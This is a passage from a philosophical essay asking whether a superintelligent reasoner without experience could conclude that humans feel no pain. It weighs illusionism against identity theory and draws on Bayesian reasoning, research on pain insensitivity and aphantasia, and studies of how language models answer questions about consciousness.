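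Yudkowsky came to the problem from AI design. He imagines an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself. If it finds that part of it systematically stores false information, it will treat that as a bug and remove it. He argues that when such an AI examines a human brain, it will also check whether the process that produces talk of consciousness is systematically wrong. If epiphenomenalism were true, it would see a physical system "uttering nonsense".

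That is close to the reasoner's imagined verdict on the person at the stove. But Yudkowsky thinks this is a problem only for epiphenomenalists. If consciousness is physical, or is a non-physical substance that acts on the brain, people who talk about it are talking about something real. He says a consistent AI that weighs evidence by probability could discover this by tracing what makes people say the word "consciousness".

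Yudkowsky's case against epiphenomenalism would still stand if someone completed a topic-neutral explanation of why people talk about consciousness. The explanation would show that the talk has a sufficient physical cause, and epiphenomenalists would still have to explain why the talk is also true. But it would undermine his broader argument that creatures without experience would be very unlikely to talk as humans do. An observer who knew the mechanism behind the talk would expect it whether or not anyone has experiences. Alexander, who tried to derive such talk from zombies' abilities, thinks in his Astral Codex Ten post that an explanation of this kind may most favor illusionism and some forms of physicalism, because epiphenomenalists still face a "baffling coincidence".

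An AI that followed Yudkowsky's idea of tracing the word "consciousness" to its cause would arrive at some brain process, with nothing left for a soul to explain. An identity theorist and an illusionist would both accept every step of the trace, but the first would say that the AI had found consciousness, and the second that it had found the process people mistake for consciousness. Yudkowsky predicts that people who knew exactly why they talk about consciousness would see what was wrong with their arguments that physics has no room for it. Perhaps they would, but an illusionist could equally predict that they would stop believing in consciousness.

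### A worked example

To see how much a complete explanation should change an observer's mind, suppose the observer has heard all the reports and divides its confidence equally among four hypotheses. It then learns that brain processes are enough to produce the reports.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
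| Illusionism: there is no experience | 0.25 | 1 | 0.332 |
| Identity: experiences are brain states | 0.25 | 1 | 0.332 |
| Epiphenomenalism: experience has no effects | 0.25 | 1 | 0.332 |
| Extra cause: experience adds something to the physical causes in the brain | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Illusionism, identity theory and epiphenomenalism all predict with certainty the finding that the brain alone can explain the reports, because all three hold that nothing outside the brain helps produce them. If experience were an extra cause, the brain alone would probably not be enough to explain them.

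The 0.01 allows for an extra cause that exists but isn't needed to explain the reports. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, for example, connect consciousness with the collapse of the quantum wave function, an event that selects one of several possible outcomes. Chalmers points out that a person might say "I am conscious" in many of the outcomes that the collapse didn't select. If so, something other than the collapse would explain the words.

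By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the finding if that hypothesis is true. This gives 0.25 each for illusionism, identity and epiphenomenalism, and 0.0025 for the extra cause. The observer then divides each number by their total, 0.7525, so that they add up to 1.

Before the finding, the observer assigned a probability of 0.75 to the existence of experience, spread over three hypotheses. Afterwards it assigns about 0.67, so a complete explanation of everything people say about their pain has lowered its confidence that anyone feels pain by only about eight percentage points.

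The example leaves out the view that experience is what causes things to happen in the brain. That view also predicts the finding with certainty, at least in the version where the physical description is complete as far as it goes. With this view included, if each of the five hypotheses starts at 0.2, the finding lowers confidence in experience from 0.80 to 0.75.

The drop can be much larger for someone who believed mainly in an extra cause. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.9 to a soul that acts on the brain, 0.05 to illusionism, and 0.025 each to identity and epiphenomenalism. The same finding would reduce their confidence in experience from 0.95 to about 0.54. For this person, the explanation of the reports does debunk most of what they believed. But illusionism becomes more probable only because the soul hypothesis becomes less probable, and its probability relative to identity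 doesn't change.

So only one of Frankish's two conclusions follows. Once an observer understands the mechanism, the reports don't favour phenomenal realism as such, because they are just as likely if illusionism is true. In that sense, step 3 is correct. But the reports don't favour illusionism over identity either, so they give the observer no reason to regard people's claims about experience as mistaken. White makes the same point without numbers, arguing that when two theories explain the same evidence, the evidence doesn't decide between them.

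White adds that realists have other evidence, such as introspection and the lack of any widely accepted physical account of consciousness. The reasoner can't use either, since it has no experiences to introspect and may have worked out a complete physical account of what people say.

The reports would still help an observer work out which people are in the relevant brain state, but not whether that state is felt. If identity theory is true, someone who says "this is agony" is far more likely to be in agony than someone who says "I'm fine".

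### Is illusionism simpler?

If the reports don't settle which hypothesis is right, the reasoner has to rely on how plausible each one was beforehand. A common guide is *parsimony*, the preference for theories that assume less.

Parsimony counts heavily against epiphenomenalism. Yudkowsky compares it with two rivals, a soul that acts on the brain and a physical account of consciousness. Epiphenomenalists have to assume that non-physical properties exist, that something unrelated to them makes people talk about them, and that the talk happens to be true. Each assumption makes the theory less probable. His comparison doesn't include illusionism, but illusionism should do well by the same method because it assumes only a physical cause for the talk.

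Frankish argues more generally that when something seems to resist physical explanation, or can be detected only from one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. He also says we can't use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), he endorses Dennett's view that researchers should thoroughly explore the ordinary possibility of an illusion before they turn to exotic theories. That is sensible advice about research, but a theory can be worth exploring first and still be false. The advice also applies less well to the superintelligence, which has already finished this research.

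Critics of illusionism commonly concede that it would be the simpler theory if only judgments, reports and reactions needed explaining, but object that experience itself is also part of the data. The reasoner can't make this objection, because judgments, reports and reactions are all the data it has. It therefore has better grounds than any human for preferring illusionism to theories on which experience is non-physical.

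Identity theory, by contrast, doesn't add anything to the world. Pautz notes that laws connecting brain states with separate experiences make a theory more complex, but identities do not. Saying that lightning is an electrical discharge, for example, doesn't add a second thing alongside the discharge. In the worked example, even if we ruled out both epiphenomenalism and the extra cause on grounds of parsimony, illusionism and identity would be left at 0.5 each.

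Illusionists can reply that identity theorists don't explain why this brain state should feel like anything. Frankish suggests that some people may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". But some identity theorists say that identities don't have explanations, and that people ask for one only because brain states and experiences still seem to them like two things. Illusionists also still have to explain why the illusion is so convincing. If the reasoner has completed that explanation, an identity theorist can use it too, to explain why a brain state seems like something more.

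Frankish's main objection to identity theory is therefore not about simplicity. He argues that it turns into illusionism when its defenders try to spell it out. People think of a feeling as private, indescribable and intrinsic, meaning that it is what it is regardless of its effects. Physicalists usually deny that it has those features. Frankish asks what is left that deserves to be called a feeling. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that there is no stable middle position: if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. (Tartaglia accepts that it is an illusion but rejects physicalism.)

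White replies that identity theorists can specify what they mean by pointing. They can say they mean whatever other realists pick out when they attend to a pain and think "*this*", and that those realists are wrong about some of its features. The reasoner could likewise use "agony" for whatever the person at the stove is attending to.

People can point at something real and still be wrong about what it is. Frankish gives the example of a wooden structure, made by the psychologist Richard Gregory, that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle. Someone who points at it and says "that triangle" has picked out a real object, but there is no triangle there. The superintelligence would have to decide whether agony is like that triangle or more like colour. When scientists learned that colours depend partly on the observer, they changed their account of what redness is but still accepted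 that tomatoes are red.

Chalmers says that for physicalists the choice is "at one level" verbal, because all sides can agree on which brain processes exist and differ only about which of them, if any, to call consciousness. He thinks physicalists should choose illusionism, because the ordinary concept of experience refers to something beyond any function in the brain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* compares the choice to one about *élan vital*, the force once supposed to make things alive. People could have kept the term as a name for the properties that define life, or dropped it as too imprecise, and biology would have been the same either way.

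Parsimony can't settle a choice between two descriptions of the same brain processes. The choice still affects step 4, since an identity theorist would tell the reasoner that agony exists and point to the brain processes that constitute it. But a reasoner that accepted this might still find nothing bad about those processes. Pautz argues that if pain is just a pattern of neural activity, it is hard to see how being bad could be part of its nature. He expects identity theorists to say instead that a sensation is bad because the person who has it wants it to stop.

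## Does it matter that the reasoner has never felt anything?

Outside evidence leaves the reasoner undecided between illusionism and the view that experiences are brain states. The person with the burned hand isn't undecided, and most people would say that's because they felt the burn. According to Step 1 of the argument, the reasoner has no such experience to rely on. Whether that weakens its judgment depends on what feeling the burn gives the person besides a strong conviction.

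### The argument from pain

In 1939 the philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is a world outside the mind by pointing out that he had two hands. Chalmers thinks a similar argument is the best one against illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, no one feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

An illusionist could try to reject the second premise by saying that people do feel pain, in a purely functional sense. Chalmers advises against this because people find it obvious that they feel pain in the ordinary sense, and an illusionist who grants that has to explain why brain processes come with a feeling. He says that if he were an illusionist, he would deny that anyone ever feels pain. On that view, all that happens is that the brain registers a state of the body, evaluates it as bad and tends to change it.

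People wrongly judge that they see fine detail across their whole visual field, and this false judgment can occur without any experience of its own. Illusionists think all talk of experience is mistaken in the same way. Chalmers finds their view coherent but thinks it is wrong, because people feel pain.

He follows the argument with an imaginary dialogue. The illusionist complains that the realist is assuming what needs proving. The realist answers that it is obvious that people feel pain, and more obvious than any philosophical theory. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious, but says that obvious claims can be false and that illusionism predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction, but says the evidence against illusionism is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. "If you were right, being me would be nothing like this," the realist says.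 The illusionist replies that being the realist is nothing like the way it seems.

Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting and that the realist can seem to be stubbornly insisting. He still sides with the realist, "as a conscious being reflecting on all the data".

The reasoner can't say that. It can follow the dialogue, check every inference, and find the brain process that made the realist say "this". But the two speakers already agree about everything it can observe. They disagree about whether the pain itself is evidence, and the reasoner has only the fact that people find their pain obvious.

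### What the person at the stove has

Chalmers gives two replies to the debunking argument from the person's own point of view. One is that an experience can be part of a belief about that experience. Balog's *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) describes how this could work. People form *phenomenal concepts*, which they apply to their experiences in introspection, by attending to an experience while they have it. The experience then serves as a sample of what the concept is about.

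Suppose a note to a decorator reads "paint the door this colour" and has a chip of paint glued to it. A copy of the words without the chip doesn't specify a colour. On this view, a zombie that says "this is agony" is using words like those on the copy, without the experience that completes them in a human. A topic-neutral explanation may account for everything the zombie and the human say, but it leaves out part of what the human believes.

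The other reply is that acquaintance, meaning direct awareness of an experience, justifies the belief. Chalmers argues that beliefs about one's own experience don't get their justification from a chain of causes, unlike beliefs based on sight, which a person has less reason to trust after learning that their eyes are faulty. If the person at the stove is directly aware of the agony, their belief that they feel it is justified even though they would have said the same words without it. This holds only if the brain processes behind the words don't interfere with that awareness.

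The reasoner can't use either reply for itself, since it has no experience to include in a belief or to be acquainted with. Its designers could make it completely certain of some of its own internal signals, but that certainty wouldn't be a substitute for experience. As Kammerer has argued, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees, a mind can be absolutely sure of something without being directly presented with it.

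The reasoner also cannot use the two replies to find out whether humans feel pain, because both assume that they do. But the replies do show that the person and the reasoner could reach different conclusions without either reasoning badly. Similarly, a careful jury may have no way to know that a defendant spent the evening alone at home, even though he knows it himself.

### Kammerer on obviousness

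In *How can you be so sure?*, Kammerer (2022) argues that Chalmers's argument from pain fails even for humans. He thinks its defenders can't give strong enough support to the premise that people feel pain without begging the question against illusionism.

According to Loginov (2024) in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, Kammerer accepts that common sense can defeat a purely philosophical claim, such as the claim that there is no external world, but not a scientific one. Nobody can refute relativity by insisting that two distant events obviously either happen at the same time or don't. Kammerer thinks illusionism has partly scientific support, so common sense can't defeat it either. Realists, he argues, need "super-Moorean" certainty, which would rule out illusionism however strong the scientific case for it and wouldn't rest on any disputed philosophical theory.

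Kammerer then asks what entitles realists to claim such certainty. A special relation to pain that guaranteed certainty would be as strange to find in a brain as felt pain itself, and an illusionist could hope to explain why people think they have it. Realists can reply that they obviously do have it, but the illusionist can challenge the claim that this is obvious, then the claim that it is obvious that it is obvious, and so on. People have strong intuitions that they feel pain, and perhaps that they can't be wrong about it, but they have none about claims further along this series. At that point realists have to appeal to a theory, such as acquaintance. Kammerer suspects that any theory strong enough to support their certainty already implies that illusionism is false.

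Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares this to an argument of David Hume's about simple sums. Since people make mistakes, Hume says, we should slightly doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. We should then doubt our estimate of that doubt, and so on until no confidence is left. Schwitzgebel points out that endless doubts can add up to a small total. Suppose the first doubt takes 5 percentage points off complete confidence and each later one takes half as much as the one before:

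5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 10

Confidence then never falls below 90%. Pain could become less obvious in the same way and still be obvious enough to defeat illusionism. Further reflection could also restore some confidence if an earlier doubt proved exaggerated.

Kammerer replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that Hume's doubts rest on the mere possibility of error, whereas his own rest on positive arguments that always push the same way. He added that the series doesn't need to be infinite, only long enough to reach a level where people have no intuitions left. Schwitzgebel was not persuaded that it would reach one, since finding something obvious may be a standing disposition rather than a separate thought for each level, much as a rock's mass disposes it to attract every other rock without a special part for each one.

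Loginov doubts that realists need super-Moorean certainty. Galileo and Einstein made predictions that observers later confirmed, and illusionism has no comparable support. That seems right, especially since the coincidence argument, one of Kammerer's two arguments, has little force against the view that experiences are brain states. But Loginov also argues that phenomenal consciousness isn't part of common sense, so the argument from pain can't refute illusionism.

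All of this concerns how much people may rely on what they find obvious. The reasoner doesn't find it obvious that anyone feels pain. If Kammerer is wrong, humans can dismiss illusionism without argument, but the reasoner still can't.

### An impartial judge or a blind one

An illusionist could regard the reasoner as the ideal judge. Frankish agrees that people have a powerful intuition that experience is real, but thinks that for now the rational policy is not to trust it. The reasoner would easily follow this policy, which humans find hard. Similarly, a pilot flying through cloud can feel sure that the plane is level when it is banking, while someone on the ground reading its instruments has no such feeling to overcome and is better placed to judge.

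A realist would instead compare a reasoner that has never felt anything to a person with no sense of smell judging whether ammonia smells. That person isn't an especially objective judge, because they lack the evidence that everyone else has.

In both cases, an outsider can find out who is right. The plane's instruments measure its angle independently of what the pilot feels. Someone who can't smell can hide ammonia in one of ten identical jars and see whether other people pick the right one. The reasoner can run similar tests on pain, but they confirm only that people are in functional pain. It therefore can't find out from outside whether it is more like the person on the ground or the person who can't smell.

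The reasoner can still notice that it never has more evidence than a well-informed human, who could study the same brain scans and set aside their own pains. At best, it is free of a bias. It also learns very little from never having come across felt agony, because it would find the same signals and words in its data whether or not anyone felt anything.

Tartaglia also thinks that physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence from which people built their physical picture of the world. If people are so badly wrong about their own experience, it is harder to see why anyone should trust the observations that support physics. The reasoner can partly avoid this problem by repeating the measurements with its own sensors.

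### The smell of ammonia

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad described a being much like the reasoner. According to Closer To Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, Broad's archangel has unlimited mathematical ability and can perceive microscopic structure. It could deduce what structure ammonia must have and predict what the gas does to the nose and nerves, but it couldn't deduce what ammonia smells like. To learn that, it would have to smell ammonia or hear about the smell from someone who had.

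Broad thought that special laws, which people can discover only by observation, connect physical structures with qualities such as smells. To discover that a certain structure goes with a certain smell, someone has to observe both. The archangel and the reasoner can observe only the structure and what people say about the smell.

If Broad's archangel concluded that ammonia has no smell because it couldn't deduce one, it would be reasoning badly. Broad concluded from the archangel's failure that the smell is something over and above the chemistry. Balog, following the philosopher Brian Loar, explains the failure differently. The smell may be a brain state that the archangel already knows all about, but the archangel lacks a phenomenal concept of it. People form phenomenal concepts by having the experience, so no amount of chemistry will supply one. An illusionist would say that the archangel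 isn't missing anything, because there are only the changes in the nose and brain, and people's belief that there is something more.

### Borrowing the word "agony"

If people can form phenomenal concepts only by having experiences, it is unclear what the reasoner would be denying if it said that no one feels agony. Balog thinks that words such as "consciousness" get their meaning from the first-person case, and that any other use of them depends on it.

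People often borrow words from those who know more. Someone who knows only that sciatica is something doctors diagnose can still say that a neighbour has it, and the remark is about sciatica. In the same way, the reasoner can use "agony" for whatever people mean by it, even if its use is parasitic on theirs. It would understand the word less well than a person born unable to feel pain, who can at least compare pain with other unpleasant feelings.

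Borrowing a word normally requires that someone else knows what it means, and if illusionism is true, no human has ever had an experience to give "agony" its felt meaning. Balog presses illusionists on this. People can form a concept of something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, by combining concepts of real things, such as a horse and a horn. But the concept of a felt pain seems too simple and direct to have been put together this way. Frankish suggests that such a concept could get its content from its role in thought and behaviour, which Balog calls hand-waving. If Frankish is right, the reasoner could study that role in full and understand "agony" as well as anyone does. If Balog is right, it would understand the word only at second hand, but it can still form some version of the thought.

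Balog also argues that illusionism contradicts itself when stated in the first person, because it amounts to saying "I am aware of *q* but *q* doesn't exist", where *q* is an experience. The reasoner would only need to say that *people claim* to be aware of *q* and that *q* doesn't exist, which sounds consistent.

Balog thinks the claim is false however anyone words it. "Water is not H2O" sounds consistent to someone who knows no chemistry, but it means the same thing as "water is not water". The reasoner would have the opposite ignorance, since it knows the chemistry of the brain but lacks the ordinary concept. So it could hold a false belief that no discovery about the brain would correct. Illusionists deny that the claim is contradictory even in the first person, because they think introspection can represent something that isn't there.

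Balog then imagines a superintelligent organism called Zombie-Mary, named after Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Zombie-Mary knows a great deal about human brains but has never felt anything. She sees a roadside accident without horror, sadness or even morbid curiosity. Balog thinks Zombie-Mary would not understand pain, or that it is bad, because people make sense of morality through their experience of suffering and flourishing. If Balog is right, the reasoner would lack both evidence that suffering is bad and a proper understanding of the claim.

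### Running a copy of a brain

One could argue that studying humans thoroughly enough would give the reasoner experiences of its own. To predict without error everything a person says and does, it would have to calculate what every particle in the person's brain does, because any approximation would sometimes go wrong. That calculation would amount to running a copy of the brain. If the original brain has experiences, the copy would have them too, and the system running the copy would know about them firsthand.

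The reasoner could learn how a burned hand led to the words "this is agony" from a model of the mechanisms involved, without tracking every particle, so it doesn't need the perfect predictions this argument assumes. The argument also assumes that running the right calculation is enough to produce experience. On some versions of the view that experiences are brain states, including the carbon-based one that Pautz describes, a copy made of silicon would say the same things as the original and feel nothing.

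Even if the copy felt pain, the reasoner would not, just as a hospital full of people in pain is not in pain itself. The reasoner would have created another witness with a burned hand, whose words it could explain as completely as anyone else's. If the copy did suffer, the reasoner would also be causing the kind of suffering it was trying to learn about.

The reasoner could go further and connect the copy's states to its own thinking, so that the reasoner felt the pain of the burn too. It might then have the missing evidence, but it would no longer lack experience.

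### Trying to fill the gap

Adam Ford, who writes about the ethics of AI, claims that a system without experience would recognise the gap in its knowledge and try to fill it. Adelstein similarly suggests that an unconscious AI might try to become conscious. Ford's claim is more plausible than it may look, because the system would only have to think that it might be missing something. In the worked example with four hypotheses, an observer with no experience of its own still assigned a probability of about two-thirds to the existence of experience, which leaves a large gap in its knowledge.

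Whether the system would try to find out how human pain feels depends on its goals. A system that valued knowledge for its own sake, or that had been told to protect whatever really matters, would have a strong reason to investigate. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would not, because it could already predict what humans will do without knowing how their pain feels, so finding out wouldn't help it make more paperclips.

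It would also have to work out how to change itself without knowing what produces experience. Theories disagree about whether the right computation is enough. Its safest choice would probably be to copy the human mechanisms as closely as possible, in living tissue if necessary, and connect them to the rest of its mind.

Suppose the system gives itself the mechanisms that make humans report pain, burns its new hand and announces that people were right all along. An unaltered copy of the system would not be persuaded, because it would have predicted the announcement from those mechanisms. A realist would say that the altered system had finally obtained the evidence it lacked, and an illusionist would say that it had acquired the human illusion. The altered system would be convinced, but Kammerer could ask it how it can be so sure, just as he could ask a person who had burned a hand on a stove.

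So Ford's claim gives a reason to expect some systems to look into the matter, and perhaps to change their minds, but it doesn't show that a system that didn't change would be making a mistake.

### Denial, agnosticism and deference

A reasoner that has never felt anything could deny that people feel agony, suspend judgment, or take their word for it.

Denial is the hardest of these to justify. It depends on rejecting whatever the best explanation doesn't mention, and that rule would wrongly rule out agony if agony were a brain state. The reasoner also has a particular reason not to apply the rule here, because it knows it lacks the usual way of finding out about experience, if experience exists.

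Step 3 of the argument supports only agnosticism, which fits the superintelligence's evidence better than dismissal does. The superintelligence would treat "people feel agony" as a claim that might well be true but that it cannot check.

The reasoner can use "agony" as people do without accepting that anyone has been in it. To defer to humans on that point, it would have to treat them as better placed than it is to know, much as Broad's archangel might believe someone who told it that ammonia smells. People often defer like this when they can't check something themselves, but they usually stop when they learn that the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The reasoner has learned this about humans, so its trust would have to depend on how plausible it found their claim before hearing it. It would also have to decide which humans to trust, since illusionists have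 the same injuries as other people but deny that anyone has ever felt agony.

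## What do people who cannot feel pain, and today's language models, make of such reports?

Like the imaginary reasoner, some people know a kind of experience only from what others say about it. People with *congenital insensitivity to pain* have never felt pain from a burn or a broken bone, and people with *aphantasia* cannot call up mental images. Unlike the reasoner, both groups have many other experiences. Language models may be closer to the reasoner, though people disagree about whether these models have any experience.

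### People born unable to feel pain

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) describes an extremely rare condition in which a person cannot perceive pain from birth. Neither heat nor inflammation hurts them. These people lack the damage signals themselves, so they are missing most of pain's function as well as its feeling. For example, no pain would make them move if they leaned on a hot stove.

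Some theories of empathy hold that people understand someone else's pain by faintly simulating it in their own brains. If so, people who cannot feel pain should be bad at judging it in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) with 12 patients who did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked or pinched them, pressed hard on their skin, or applied temperatures of 0°C and 50°C.

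The patients, who cannot feel pain, read descriptions of events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. Their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally. They were also about as likely as other people to infer pain from facial expressions.

They did worse with video clips of accidents, according to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a post on the blog The Neurocritic. In one clip a skateboarder fell on their back, and in another a woman fell forward on a treadmill. The clips didn't show the victims' faces or include any cries. The patients rated these accidents as significantly less painful than other people did, felt less upset by them, and varied more in their ratings. Patients who scored high on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings than those who scored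 low, but empathy scores made no such difference in the comparison group.

So the patients had learned from other people which things hurt and by how much, but this helped them less when nobody described the injury or reacted to it. The reasoner would probably judge the clips better than they did, because it could work out what a fall does to the spine and how that affects the brain.

But in every test, the patients rated *how much* pain someone was in. A patient who believed that people "in pain" only wince and pull away, without feeling anything, could have given the same ratings as everyone else, and so could the reasoner. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others and feel empathy for them, but they didn't ask whether the patients had ever doubted that pain feels like anything.

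In a later brain-imaging study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron compared 13 patients with 13 other people as they watched scenes of pain. The patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded normally. Both areas also respond when most people are in pain themselves, which could suggest that the patients' brains were simulating a pain they had never had. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another possibility, that these areas respond to anything that stands out as important, whether or not it is painful.

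According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and his colleagues suggest that the patients used emotional perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the pain. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who commented on the study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, thinks people may do something similar when they feel for a dog with a hurt tail, or when a man tries to understand menstrual pain.

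If this is right, the patients are a poor guide to how the reasoner would respond to such reports. They can draw on fear, disgust and grief to imagine how bad an injury must be, but the reasoner would have none of these. The patients with the least emotional empathy also gave the lowest ratings.

### Galton's breakfast table

Children who can't feel pain find out early that they are unusual, because other children cry when they fall over. People who have no mental images can much more easily go through life without noticing that others do.

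In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), the English scientist Francis Galton described asking people to think of that morning's breakfast table and say how bright and sharp the picture was and whether its colours were natural. To his astonishment, most of the scientists he first asked protested that they had no mental images. They had assumed that phrases such as "the mind's eye" were figures of speech, and thought it fanciful of him to take them literally. Galton compared them to colour-blind people who had not yet discovered their defect.

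These scientists did roughly what the reasoner does in the argument. They heard sincere reports of something inner, found nothing like it in themselves, and settled on an interpretation that didn't require it to exist, but they were wrong about most other people.

Galton exaggerated how common it was for scientists to lack mental images. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated his survey for *Scientists Are Not Deficient in Mental Imagery* (2006) and found no modern scientist who completely lacked them. They also found that Galton's published data didn't support his claim. But some people do lack mental images, and in 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia.

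For more than a century the evidence consisted almost entirely of what people said, so one could suspect that everybody had much the same inner life and some people just described it more colourfully. Researchers needed a test on which people who have mental images would perform differently from people who don't.

In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different pattern, such as green vertical stripes and red horizontal stripes. Most people see only one pattern at a time, and the two alternate. Someone who imagines the red stripes beforehand is more likely to see red first. In *The Blind Mind* (2018), Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested 15 people with aphantasia and found that trying to imagine a pattern had no effect on which one they saw first.

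Another test measured pupil size. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, much as they do at the sight of it. In *The Pupillary Light Response as a Physiological Index of Aphantasia* (2022), Lachlan Kay, Keogh and colleagues found no sign of this in people with aphantasia, though their pupils reacted normally to real light. Their pupils also widened when they were asked to imagine four shapes instead of one. Pupils widen during mental effort, so this suggests that the participants were trying to form the images.

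More recent results, reported by Shuai Chang and colleagues in *Imageless Imagery in Aphantasia Revealed by Early Visual Cortex Decoding* (2025), are less clear-cut. The researchers scanned people with and without aphantasia as they tried to imagine patterns. From activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, they could tell what someone was trying to imagine equally well in both groups. In people with aphantasia, however, this activity didn't match the activity produced by seeing the patterns. So a person's visual cortex can hold information about a pattern they are trying to imagine even when they report no image.

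The case of Galton's scientists is partly a warning to the reasoner. They thought there were probably no mental images because they could make sense of other people's words without supposing that such images existed. Experiments could have corrected them even if they never had an image themselves, because having images affects what people see and how their pupils respond.

Felt pain would be much harder to establish this way. A complete topic-neutral explanation of human behaviour already covers the rivalry results and the pupil responses, including the signal in the visual cortex that favours one pattern over another and exactly which people lack it. The tests convinced people because nearly everyone involved already accepted that seeing is an experience, and only needed to learn that some people have a weaker version of it with their eyes shut. People with aphantasia can see, so they know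 what sort of thing a mental picture would be, but the reasoner has no experience from which to extend the idea.

### Why a language model's agreement is weak evidence

A *large language model* is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by humans. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. If someone describes a burned hand to a chatbot today, it will usually reply that this sounds awful, and if they ask whether suffering is bad, it will usually say yes.

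A language model's statements that people suffer are not independent evidence that they do, because the model was trained on people's complaints, memoirs and arguments about pain. A model that predicts this text well will reproduce what people say about pain whether the model itself feels pain, only humans feel it, or illusionism is true and nobody does. Its statements therefore don't favour any of these possibilities. Agreement among many models doesn't help either, because they were trained on much the same text.

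*Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind Perception* describes how a language model's answers about which things have minds can resemble people's, even though the structure inside the model that produces them differs from human social thinking.

Models' statements about themselves are an even worse guide, because they change with how developers train the models. *The state of AI consciousness research* reports that in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models strongly endorsed the statement "I am phenomenally conscious". Models that had completed only the first stage of training, predicting text, endorsed it too, but more weakly. Developers later routinely trained assistants to deny having inner states, and these denials are no more informative than the earlier claims.

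One remedy would be to train a model on text with all talk of experience removed. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested something similar in 2017 as a test of whether a machine is conscious. They would keep the machine from learning about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. The small colour program by Muehlhauser and Shlegeris could not have learned about consciousness from human text, since it read none, but its programmers had written its axioms by hand.

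To test the argument about the reasoner, researchers would need a further stage. The reasoner has read people's reports of agony and is looking for the best explanation of them, but a model trained only on the filtered text would have no such reports to explain. Researchers could first train a model on that text until it was good at science in general, then show it people's reports of pain, along with what neuroscientists know about the brain, and ask what accounts for the reports.

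If the model replied that people probably have states that feel like something, that would support Adelstein's suggestion that an unconscious AI could infer that experience exists. If it described only functional pain, or said that people are mistaken about themselves, that would support the sceptical argument. It would be surprising if the model began talking about its own feelings before it had read any human reports, but this would be limited evidence that it had them. An illusionist would say that the model had developed an introspective mechanism like ours, with the same illusion built in.

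Filtering out every mention of experience would be very difficult. Removing philosophy books would be easy, but people also mention experience in recipes ("until it tastes sweet"), medical records and nearly all fiction. A filter strict enough to catch all of this would remove much of what the model needs to understand people, and a looser one would leave enough hints for the model to infer the idea.

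### How models answer philosophers' questions

Researchers have asked existing models philosophical questions. Many have used the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on consciousness, ethics and other subjects.

The philosopher David Freeborn asked a range of language models philosophical questions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, even though their makers advertise them as having different outlooks. The models were more inclined than philosophers to favour vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat. They also tended to treat reasons, rather than value, as the basic idea in ethics.

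Several models give similar answers, and those answers side with animals. Freeborn suggests that this may come from the training data and from the instructions that companies give their models, though someone hoping for hedonist convergence might find the agreement encouraging. He also warns against calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure in conversation.

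The wording of a question can greatly change a chatbot's answer. In informal trials in 2025, chatbots asked to reason impartially about what matters tended to name suffering, wellbeing and consciousness, but when asked only "Does anything matter?" they gave existentialist or nihilistic answers. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an amateur comparison of five models, asked each one how it would answer "if you had opinions". That wording invites a model to answer as a plausible, made-up philosopher would.

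Models also seem to portray philosophers as more alike than they are. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models predict the answers of 277 real philosophers, and found much less disagreement among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones. The models tended to give specialists in the same field very similar views. Because the study measured how well models imitate other people, it doesn't show what the models would say for themselves. But the results suggest caution about any consensus among models on consciousness, since this kind of flattening would hide minority views such as illusionism.

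### Changing what a model says about itself

A more direct approach is to make a model more or less likely to call itself conscious, then check whether its answers about other beings change. If a model that denied its own experience also started to express doubt about ours, this would be a small-scale version of what the argument predicts.

Some well-known experiments test only what models say about themselves, so they can't settle what models make of human reports of suffering. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing. The models then reliably described having experiences, while under most comparison prompts they nearly always denied it. In a Llama model, suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play made such claims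 more common. These results are evidence about what controls a model's claims about itself.

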